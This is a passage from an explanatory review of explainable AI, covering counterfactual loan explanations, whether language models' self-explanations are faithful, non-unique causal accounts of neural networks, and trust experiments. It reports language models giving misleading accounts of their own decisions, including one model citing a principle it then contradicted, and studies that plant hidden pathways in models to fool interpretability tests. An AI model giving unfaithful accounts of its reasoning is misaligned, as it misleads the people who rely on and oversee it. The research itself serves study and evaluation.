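In the second interview, participants chose the counterfactual that was closer according to their own weights 80% of the time. They also had limits, such as one participant who couldn't realistically imagine a raise of more than 20% without changing jobs. A model combining the weights and limits predicted participants' choices with 84% accuracy, but this figure comes from only 32 cases, drawn from the same interviews that inspired the model.

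These results support Barocas and colleagues' objection to comparing features by their spread in the training data. They also suggest that a lender could do much better by asking applicants what they find difficult, without gathering information about the rest of their lives.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write a counterfactual about its own decision, but nothing guarantees that the counterfactual is true unless somebody runs the altered case. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers recorded each model's answer for every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where the answers changed. They then asked each model how each case would have to differ for the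 model to give the opposite answer.

The models' counterfactuals usually worked, but they changed far more than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

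Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more encouraging results from a different test, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model would answer for a similar patient, who differs in at most two features.
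3. The predictor makes the prediction again after reading the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also slightly more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than those written by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

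But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6–9% for the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

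The two sets of findings are compatible. An explanation that mentions blood pressure can help an observer guess that a patient with much lower pressure would get a different answer, even if the model can't identify the reading at which its answer changes. A refused loan applicant usually needs the exact figure that would change the decision, so a lender that uses a language model should run the altered application through it instead of relying on the model's explanation. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments, but their explanations may not be any more faithful, since the 2026 experiment found no clear link between size and faithfulness among commercial models. Neither experiment gave the models an obvious reason to deceive.

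### What individual advice leaves out

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk makes a political objection to counterfactual explanations of government decisions. They attribute a refusal to something about the individual and take the system's rules for granted. People also have to accept the advice about what to change on authority, since they can't see the reasons behind it. Pamuk imagines a foreign student who learns that she would have kept her US visa if she had removed certain phrases from her social media posts. The advice might help other students keep their visas, but it would also give the government more power over what they say.

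Such advice would not help the public to judge the system either. When school exams in the UK were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the largest reductions. A counterfactual might have shown one of these students that a higher rank within their school would have earned a better grade, but it would not have shown that the system favoured private schools. Pamuk argues that the public could challenge the algorithm because the government explained its aims, such as limiting grade inflation, and how they had shaped the results. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator resigned.

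Pamuk wants officials to give public justifications of this kind, covering what a system is for, how its designers weighed different errors, and who gains or loses from it. The public could then debate these choices and hold officials responsible for them.

Defenders of counterfactuals reply that people need to be able to plan their lives, and that knowing how to reverse a bad decision helps them do so. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals increase what people can achieve, but thinks they also make people dependent on the system. The objection is strong if governments offer counterfactuals instead of public justification, but much weaker if they offer both. Counterfactuals can also provide evidence for a public challenge, like the one showing that a bail model would have released a defendant if he had been white. For that to happen, somebody other than the system's operator would have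 to choose which counterfactuals to compute.

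## Do causal accounts of a neural network pick out one true mechanism?

If overwriting some neurons changes a network's answer, those neurons can affect the answer. Researchers who use causal methods usually also want to show that the network reaches its answers by a particular series of steps. But two different series of steps may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. One of the main disputes about causal explanations is now whether a network's mechanism is identifiable in this sense.

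### Two accounts of three neurons

Suppose a lender's network approves applicants only if they have a job, a clean payment record and some savings. Each fact is recorded as 1 or 0. Three neurons each copy one fact, and the network approves the applicant if the neurons' values add up to more than 2.5.

One researcher proposes that the network first computes whether the applicant is reliable, meaning they have a job and a clean record, and then checks for savings. Another proposes that it first computes whether the applicant is financially sound, meaning they have a clean record and savings, and then checks for a job. Both test their accounts in the usual way, by copying neuron values from a source applicant to a base applicant.

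Suppose the base has a clean record and savings but no job, and the source has a job and a clean record but no savings. The first researcher copies the job and record neurons. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the network approves, as the first account predicts for a reliable applicant with savings. The second researcher copies the record and savings neurons. The total is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and the network refuses, as the second account predicts. Both accounts correctly predict the network's decision for all 64 possible pairings of a source with a base.

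Yet the network only adds three numbers, so it contains neither intermediate step. If a clerk typed 2 instead of 1 for the savings of someone with no job and a clean record, the total would be 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 and the network would approve, although both accounts predict a refusal.

### How many accounts fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the accounts that fit very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute this in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons, including at least one for each algorithm, that passed every intervention.

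They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 possible interpretations each. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations.

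*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of this to overdetermination, in which several separate pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends checking AI analyses in a similar way, by repeating them on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps.

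Tiny networks might be a special case, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on two-step questions. The answer to one question was Scar, and to reach it the model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the harder question. The model then preferred "Simba". Swaps of this kind changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while swapping 12 random neurons never changed it.

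That is good evidence that the 12 neurons matter. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

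In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried anything specific to Paris. The zeroing result was therefore not enough to show that these neurons held the model's knowledge of capitals.

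### When the translation does the work

To find a concept spread over many neurons, researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which represent the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test the algorithm, they convert the activations from two runs, swap the numbers that represent one variable, convert the result back and let the network finish running.

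Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as they do for text.
- Every input leaves a different pattern of activations in every layer.
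- In every layer, some pattern exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input produces its own pattern, a complicated enough map can identify the input and label its pattern with whatever values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map has to convert the new combination of labels into a pattern that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. In effect the map carries out the algorithm, so we learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score.

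The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which one of two friends gives something to the other. The model has to name the friend who receives it. The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. With a flexible map, it matched Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time, although a random network can't do the task. One model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout the model's training, including before the first step.

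A linear map, which can do little more than rotate the activations, came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model. Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore makes the test somewhat informative again. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, which is the dilemma in their title.

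Testing the map on new cases also helps. When the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences, the flexible map scored badly, so it had probably memorised names instead of finding a general step in the network. But none of these restrictions guarantees a unique account, since two accounts fitted the lender's three neurons even though those needed no map.

### States that a network never enters

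Interventions can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two classes, here called "approve" and "refuse". The network computes a score from three units and approves if the score is above zero. To turn a refusal into an approval, a researcher adds the average difference in activations between the two classes to the activations of the refused case.

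| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approved case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second approved case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both refused cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First refused case after the intervention | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Second refused case after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but the first refused case changed only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every real applicant. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the network's own way of approving people.

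Researchers have found that three popular kinds of intervention push language models outside their normal range of activations. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some values by up to 15 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Such changes can be harmless if later layers ignore them. If a change instead activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the result can still show that researchers can steer the model this way, but not that the model normally works this way.

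In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how easily researchers could be fooled. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range did worse than guessing at detecting misleading interventions, because these tended to stay closer to normal than the genuine ones. A program searching for the most effective intervention usually found the planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on them.

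Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways in the unmodified models. Their test restricts later neurons to the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on activity outside that range. This is reassuring, but the test rarely detects pathways in which only the combination of neuron values is abnormal. When such pathways were planted, it caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them, compared with 80% to 94% for planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

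### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who study the inside of neural networks to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists normally have to. They examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally and four stated none. Five treated a good score on a test as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so in part.

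Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only abstracts and basic details, where nobody would expect one. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. The audit is therefore decent evidence that well-known papers leave assumptions out, but only weak evidence of how common this is.

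The assumptions themselves are more useful than the counts, because each corresponds to a known way of going wrong.

| Method | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen parts include every causal pathway | Two separate groups of neurons can each change the answer |
| Activation patching | Patching doesn't activate dormant pathways | Unit 3 produces an approval |
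| Activation patching | The measured output reflects the property of interest | Zeroing neurons weakens the answer "Paris" without removing anything specific to Paris |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions | A two-neuron network gives every ordinary answer correctly but fails some swaps |
| Causal abstraction | The search finds a real match and not a statistical accident | A flexible map fits a network with random weights |

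Lin and Liu would require authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They accept that the sections written to meet this requirement could turn into boilerplate.

### Better statistics and a test of equivalence

Some of the uncertainty is sampling error, which researchers can reduce. Asiaee provides error margins that stay valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good. The margins also stay valid if researchers concentrate on cases where the explanation seems likely to fail and reweight the results to account for this. In several of the experiments, the more efficient version of the method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler one.

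Asiaee applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task like the one about the two friends. Researchers had already identified a circuit of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Restoring those heads recovered an estimated 97% of the model's normal behaviour, and 357 runs were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. But a circuit with just three of those heads recovered 96% and also passed the 95% threshold, after 840 runs. Asiaee says the method solves estimation but not identification. It can certify that several circuits work well, but it can't determine which one is the mechanism.

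The scores also depend on how severe the interventions are. One simplified version of a digit-recognition network agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that an explanation is "98% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the test.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. If the two networks work alike, each network's activations should resemble the other network's at least as closely as they resemble those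 of its own variants.

They tested the idea on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted. On a scale where 1 means two networks are indistinguishable by the comparison, different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting methods. On the task about the two friends, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

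A bank or regulator could use such a test to study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one. But it would still have to explain the small model. The test also compares activations using linear maps, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

### Do we need a single mechanism?

Some researchers think that having several valid explanations is harmless. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which posit different basic quantities but give identical predictions. Descriptions at different levels can also coexist. "The network approves people who have all three things" and "the network adds three numbers and compares the total with 2.5" are both true of the lender's network.

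Méloux and colleagues accept this kind of pluralism, but they compared explanations that had the same purpose and level, and still found thousands that conflicted. A pragmatist can reply that even these are acceptable if they help people predict and control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes roughly this view, and asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer and how uncertain the answers are.

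The pragmatic reply works better for showing that a network uses a piece of information, which takes only one pathway, than for showing that it doesn't, which requires ruling out every pathway. Suppose a regulator tells a lender to stop its network from using applicants' ages, and an engineer finds and disables a group of neurons that carries age into the decision. If a second group can do the same job, the network may go on using age even though the engineer's account of the first group was accurate.

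### When the causal graph of the world is wrong

Causal models of people's finances have a similar weakness, with fewer ways to fix it. A researcher can overwrite any neuron in a network to see what changes, but a lender can't raise people's incomes to measure how much of the extra money they save. The lender has to build the causal graph, the diagram of what affects what, from records and expert opinion.

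Our original applicant, who scores 20 and needs 50, was told that a raise of 21.4 thousand would be enough, because people who earn more also save more. Income and savings do rise together in the lender's records, but at least three causal graphs would explain this, and the advice is correct under only one of them.

| Why income and savings rise together | Savings after the raise | Score after the raise | Decision |
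|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income leads people to save more | 9.3 | 50 | Approval |
| Older people tend to have both more income and more savings | 5 | 41.4 | Refusal |
| People with savings can hold out for better-paid jobs | 5 | 41.4 | Refusal |

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show how one particular person would respond. Suppose a trial showed that people save a fifth of a raise on average. Everyone might save a fifth, or half might save two fifths and the rest nothing. In the second case, half of the applicants in this position would be refused again even after following the advice.

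A cautious lender could give only advice that works under every plausible graph. Here that would be the same raise of 30 thousand as in the ordinary counterfactual explanation, so the applicant would not benefit from the causal model.

### What a layperson could conclude

Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that, in tests, changing the part of the network that carries payment records changed the decision. The applicant may reasonably conclude that payment records can affect decisions like theirs, but not that the network refused them solely because of their payment record, that it ignored their age, or that a better payment record would make them more likely to repay a loan.

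People may well draw those stronger conclusions anyway. Tešić and Hahn's participants, for example, took counterfactuals about an AI system as advice on how to earn more. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent explanation and find conflicting ones unsatisfying. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of research into how networks work internally.

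None of the network studies described here tested how laypeople interpret such accounts. A simple experiment would be to show people a correct account of one pathway and ask them whether the network might also be using another.

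## Do explanations raise users' trust?

In the husky experiment, explanations reduced the number of students who trusted the classifier from 10 to 3, because they exposed a deliberately bad model. Most later experiments have used systems that work reasonably well. Their results range from no detectable effect on trust to a clear increase, partly because the researchers measured trust in different ways.

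### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can ask people whether they trust a system or watch whether they follow its advice, and the results can differ. One loan officer might rate their trust in a credit score at 4 out of 5 but still override the score on difficult applications. Another might rate their trust at 2 but follow the score every time because checking an application takes twenty minutes.

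The position paper *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers often fail to separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and that this may be one reason experiments on explanations disagree. Visser and colleagues found several papers in which questionnaires and behaviour gave conflicting results, and they recommend collecting both. They also suggest measuring distrust separately, since an explanation can help people recognise wrong outputs as well as right ones.

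Questionnaires also differ. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that researchers have used. Some concern a single task, such as whether people trusted the AI "to correctly grade the injuries". Another is simply "Do you trust in AI?", and a person could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. One study had participants rate the statement "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions", which relies on them to estimate the application's effect. An experiment should measure that effect by comparing people with and without the application.

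Trust is also hard to measure from behaviour, because people can agree with a system without relying on it. Suppose a loan officer makes the same decision as the model on 80 of 100 applications. If the officer would have made 70 of those decisions anyway, only the other 10 show reliance. Researchers can address this by recording people's decisions before and after they see the system's advice, or by letting people choose whether to have the system decide for them.

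### Ninety studies and one correlation

Atf and Lewis published a meta-analysis of research on explainability and trust in April 2025. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024, got 1,305 results, and kept the 90 that reported the necessary statistics. The combined correlation between explainability and trust was 0.204 assuming every study measures the same underlying effect, and 0.196 if the effect can vary between studies.

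A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If half of a large group received explanations and half did not, a random person who received them would trust the system more than a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but mostly "weak" in the body of the paper. "Weak" is correct by the scale they use, on which 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

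The correlation also varies widely around this average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies, with the rest due to chance. Their figures imply that about 95% of the true correlations lie between 0.01 and 0.38, assuming they follow a bell curve. So explanations may have almost no effect on trust in some settings and a moderate effect in others.

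A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because survey respondents who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously. It also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved, which the next section covers. The combined figure includes very different kinds of explanation. Thirty of the studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME, 25 used readable models, and 20 used visual methods such as integrated gradients. Two thirds of all the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the result is mainly about what people say. To compare the types of explanation, we need experiments that give different explanations of the same system.

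### Attributions, single counterfactuals and ranges

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, randomly assigned 236 online participants to four groups. Everyone estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and another also saw SHAP values. The other two groups saw counterfactuals describing a house for which the AI would have predicted a price 50,000 lower. One of these groups saw a single value for each feature, and the other saw a range. For example, a participant in the first might learn that a living area of 90 square metres would have lowered the prediction by 50,000, while a participant in the second might learn that any area between 85 and 95 square metres would have done so.

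The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions and any explanations, and estimated the true prices.
2. They saw 20 more houses, and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction before learning the answers.
3. For each of 30 further houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

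The third part measured reliance without showing participants any explanations, so their choices reflected the opinion of the AI they had already formed. The group that had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), but the groups that had seen SHAP values or single-value counterfactuals did not.

The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of the 30 houses. For these houses, every group left most decisions to the AI, and explanations made no significant difference. People who know they are missing information may defer to the AI regardless of what they have learned about it.

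Röber and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges. Their tests mostly compare each group with the group that had no explanations. If one type of explanation differs significantly from no explanation and another doesn't, it doesn't follow that the first is better than the second. On the price estimates in the first part, for example, the difference from no explanation was significant for ranges (p < 0.05) and narrowly missed significance for single-value counterfactuals (p = 0.079), but there was no significant difference between the types of explanation.

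People who saw ranges relied more on the AI, but neither the ranges nor the other explanations made people significantly better at guessing its predictions.

### "If" and "because"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactuals with sentences containing "because". Their 127 participants predicted the decisions of an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. They made 40 predictions with feedback and an explanation after each one, then 40 more without either. They then completed an eight-question trust questionnaire developed for the DARPA programme, with possible scores from 8 to 40.

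| Group | Example of what participants saw | Correct predictions | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 20.2 |
| No explanation | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group trusted the app significantly more than the causal group did, and gave higher ratings on all eight questions. But neither group differed significantly from the people who received no explanation. About half of the large gap between the two groups came from the counterfactual group trusting the app more than people who received no explanation, and about half from the causal group trusting it less.

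The two kinds of explanation also led to similar accuracy, but only the counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations. Warren and colleagues worry about cases like this, in which people prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. They suggest that the "because" sentences scored badly because they only repeated what participants could already see, for example that John had drunk 4 units.

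Later experiments with a similar app focused on how helpful people found the explanations and how accurate their judgements were, rather than on trust. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" sentences, but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. Counterfactuals made participants' judgements more accurate when they had to decide whether they themselves would drive. When the researchers reversed all of the app's decisions, participants no longer preferred counterfactuals. They also found the explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for a fictional chemical-safety app with the same logic, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice the mistakes.

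The "causal" explanations in these experiments were only sentences about a single input. Nobody built a structural causal model or intervened on a network's neurons. None of the trust experiments described here tested a causal account of what happens inside a network, so they provide no evidence about whether such an account would raise trust. An experiment that tested this would also have to separate trust in the network from trust in the experts who interpret it.

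### Harder to understand but easier to follow

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to act as loan officers. After some practice, each participant accepted or rejected eight loan applications and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation in the form of similar past cases, a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual.

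People rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the feature attributions (p = 0.015), though this rating did not test what they had understood. Yet counterfactuals increased agreement with the AI when it was right. A researcher who relied only on these ratings might have concluded that counterfactuals were the least useful kind of explanation. However, Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes its findings more likely to be due to chance.

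The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect, and the researchers had predicted it. The odds that participants would agree with the AI were more than three times as high when its stated confidence was high. But participants were also more accurate on these cases, which may have been easier applications, so some of the agreement may reflect decisions they would have made by themselves rather than reliance on the AI.

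### Experiments in which trust rose

In Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues' *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (2025), 213 participants cooked virtual eggs in an imaginary machine. An AI recommended settings, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, and participants adjusted them until the egg was soft-boiled. They cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations used a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text to show which settings to change.

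The average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on a questionnaire with 19 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. This is a rise of about 0.14 points per question. The format made no significant difference to trust.

Trust may have increased for at least two other reasons. Participants always made the eggs without explanations first, so they had more practice by the time they saw the explanations. The explanations also gave useful instructions, and the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. People may have trusted the system more because it helped them succeed, which is a good reason to trust it but is different from understanding how it reached its recommendations. A refused loan applicant rarely sees the advice succeed before deciding whether to trust it.

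In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a language model can make technical explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven charts and images from methods such as SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, with and without a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

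| | Chart or image alone | With added text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

(The increases come from unrounded figures.)

The researchers then estimated how much of the increase in trust was linked to the increase in perceived understanding. For every point that someone's rating of their understanding rose, their trust rose by about 0.68 points. The 0.35-point increase in perceived understanding was therefore linked to a 0.24-point increase in trust (0.35 × 0.68), which is nearly the whole increase of 0.26. Trust generally didn't rise among people who didn't feel they understood more.

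This doesn't prove that better understanding caused the trust. Participants rated both statements for each chart, and someone who liked the text might have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues also accept that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. In the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, people rated their understanding much lower once they had to explain a decision in detail, which Truss and colleagues didn't ask their participants to do.

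The researchers also instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy in the texts. In the text for a heat map of a circuit board, for example, participants read that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That gives even someone who can't read the map a reason to trust the system. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of clearer explanations from the effect of reported improvements in accuracy.

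Three other studies also report higher trust:

- In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants trusted an AI reviewer significantly more when it attached full explanations to specific changes in the code than when it gave none. The test statistics correspond to 34 participants.
- In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists looked for brief awakenings in recordings of people's sleep. Their average trust was 7.3 for a black-box system and 8.8 for one with explanations, slightly above their 8.4 for their own manual work. One participant who performed poorly seemed to trust the system too much.
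- In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used loan approvals, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones.

### What might reconcile the results

The decision a person receives may affect how they respond to an explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two explanations a fictional consumer would prefer. In the larger of their two studies, with 960 participants, people preferred lists of important features to counterfactuals when the lender had approved the loan, but showed no significant preference when it had refused. This makes sense, because an approved applicant has little use for a description of how they could have been refused. However, the studies measured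 preference, and people may prefer an explanation without trusting the lender any more.

None of the experiments described here tested explanations on people whom a lender had actually refused. Participants played the loan officer, used an app or imagined somebody else's application. A refused applicant has lost something and may suspect the lender's motives, so these results may not apply to real refusals.

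The kind of expertise people have probably matters too. In the preliminary loan study, explanations influenced novices most, while experts adjusted their trust to how good each system was. The people who gained most from the language model's texts had rarely used explanation tools before, but people who used AI more often in daily life also gained more trust from the texts. The sleep specialists reported higher trust with explanations even though they knew the subject well. A bank therefore can't safely use tests on its own data scientists to predict how its customers will react.

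The task also affects what an explanation can add. The egg-cooking explanations contained instructions people could use immediately, and feedback showed them whether the instructions had worked. A "because" sentence that repeats a number already on the screen gives people nothing new to act on.

The design of the experiments may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. In the egg, chart and code-review experiments, every participant rated the system both with and without the full explanation. They could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their ratings to match. Warren et al. and Röber et al. gave each person only one version, and only counterfactuals with ranges raised trust significantly above the level without explanations.

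But experiments of this second kind can miss a small effect. In the drink-driving experiment, the counterfactual group scored 3 points higher on trust than the group without explanations. This difference is about 0.44 standard deviations, close to the 0.41 that a correlation of 0.2 would imply. With just over 40 people in each group, an experiment would fail to detect an effect of that size more than half the time. Warren and colleagues' nonsignificant result is therefore consistent with the small average increase that Atf and Lewis found.

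## Is the trust that explanations produce deserved?

Explanations seem to raise users' trust slightly on average. The extra trust is deserved only if it is calibrated, meaning that people follow the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Some experiments suggest that explanations can increase overreliance, which is following the system's advice when it is wrong.

### A hundred loan decisions

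Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications, and its advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20. The officer either follows the advice or does the opposite, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Officer follows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 6 | 16 | 20 |
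| **All advice followed** | **66** | **80** | **100** |
| **Right decisions** | **74** | **68** | **80** |

With explanations, the officer follows 80 of 100 pieces of advice instead of 66, but only 4 of the 14 additional pieces are correct, so accuracy falls from 74% to 68%. A researcher who measured only reliance would miss this drop and see a success. The officer follows 75% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice without explanations, but 80% of both with them, and so no longer distinguishes between the two.

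Accuracy isn't a sufficient test either. An officer who follows all of the model's advice makes the most correct decisions in the table, but uses no judgement and would do just as badly as the model if it got worse. To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers have to report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### What explanations add to accuracy

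Most of the evidence is about accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles in which people chose between two answers, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. Some experiments compared people who had AI with explanations to people who had no help, and others to people who had the same kind of AI without explanations.

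| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Unexplained AI | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people using an AI with explanations would score about 5 points higher than people working alone, but only about 1 point higher than people using an AI without explanations. Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

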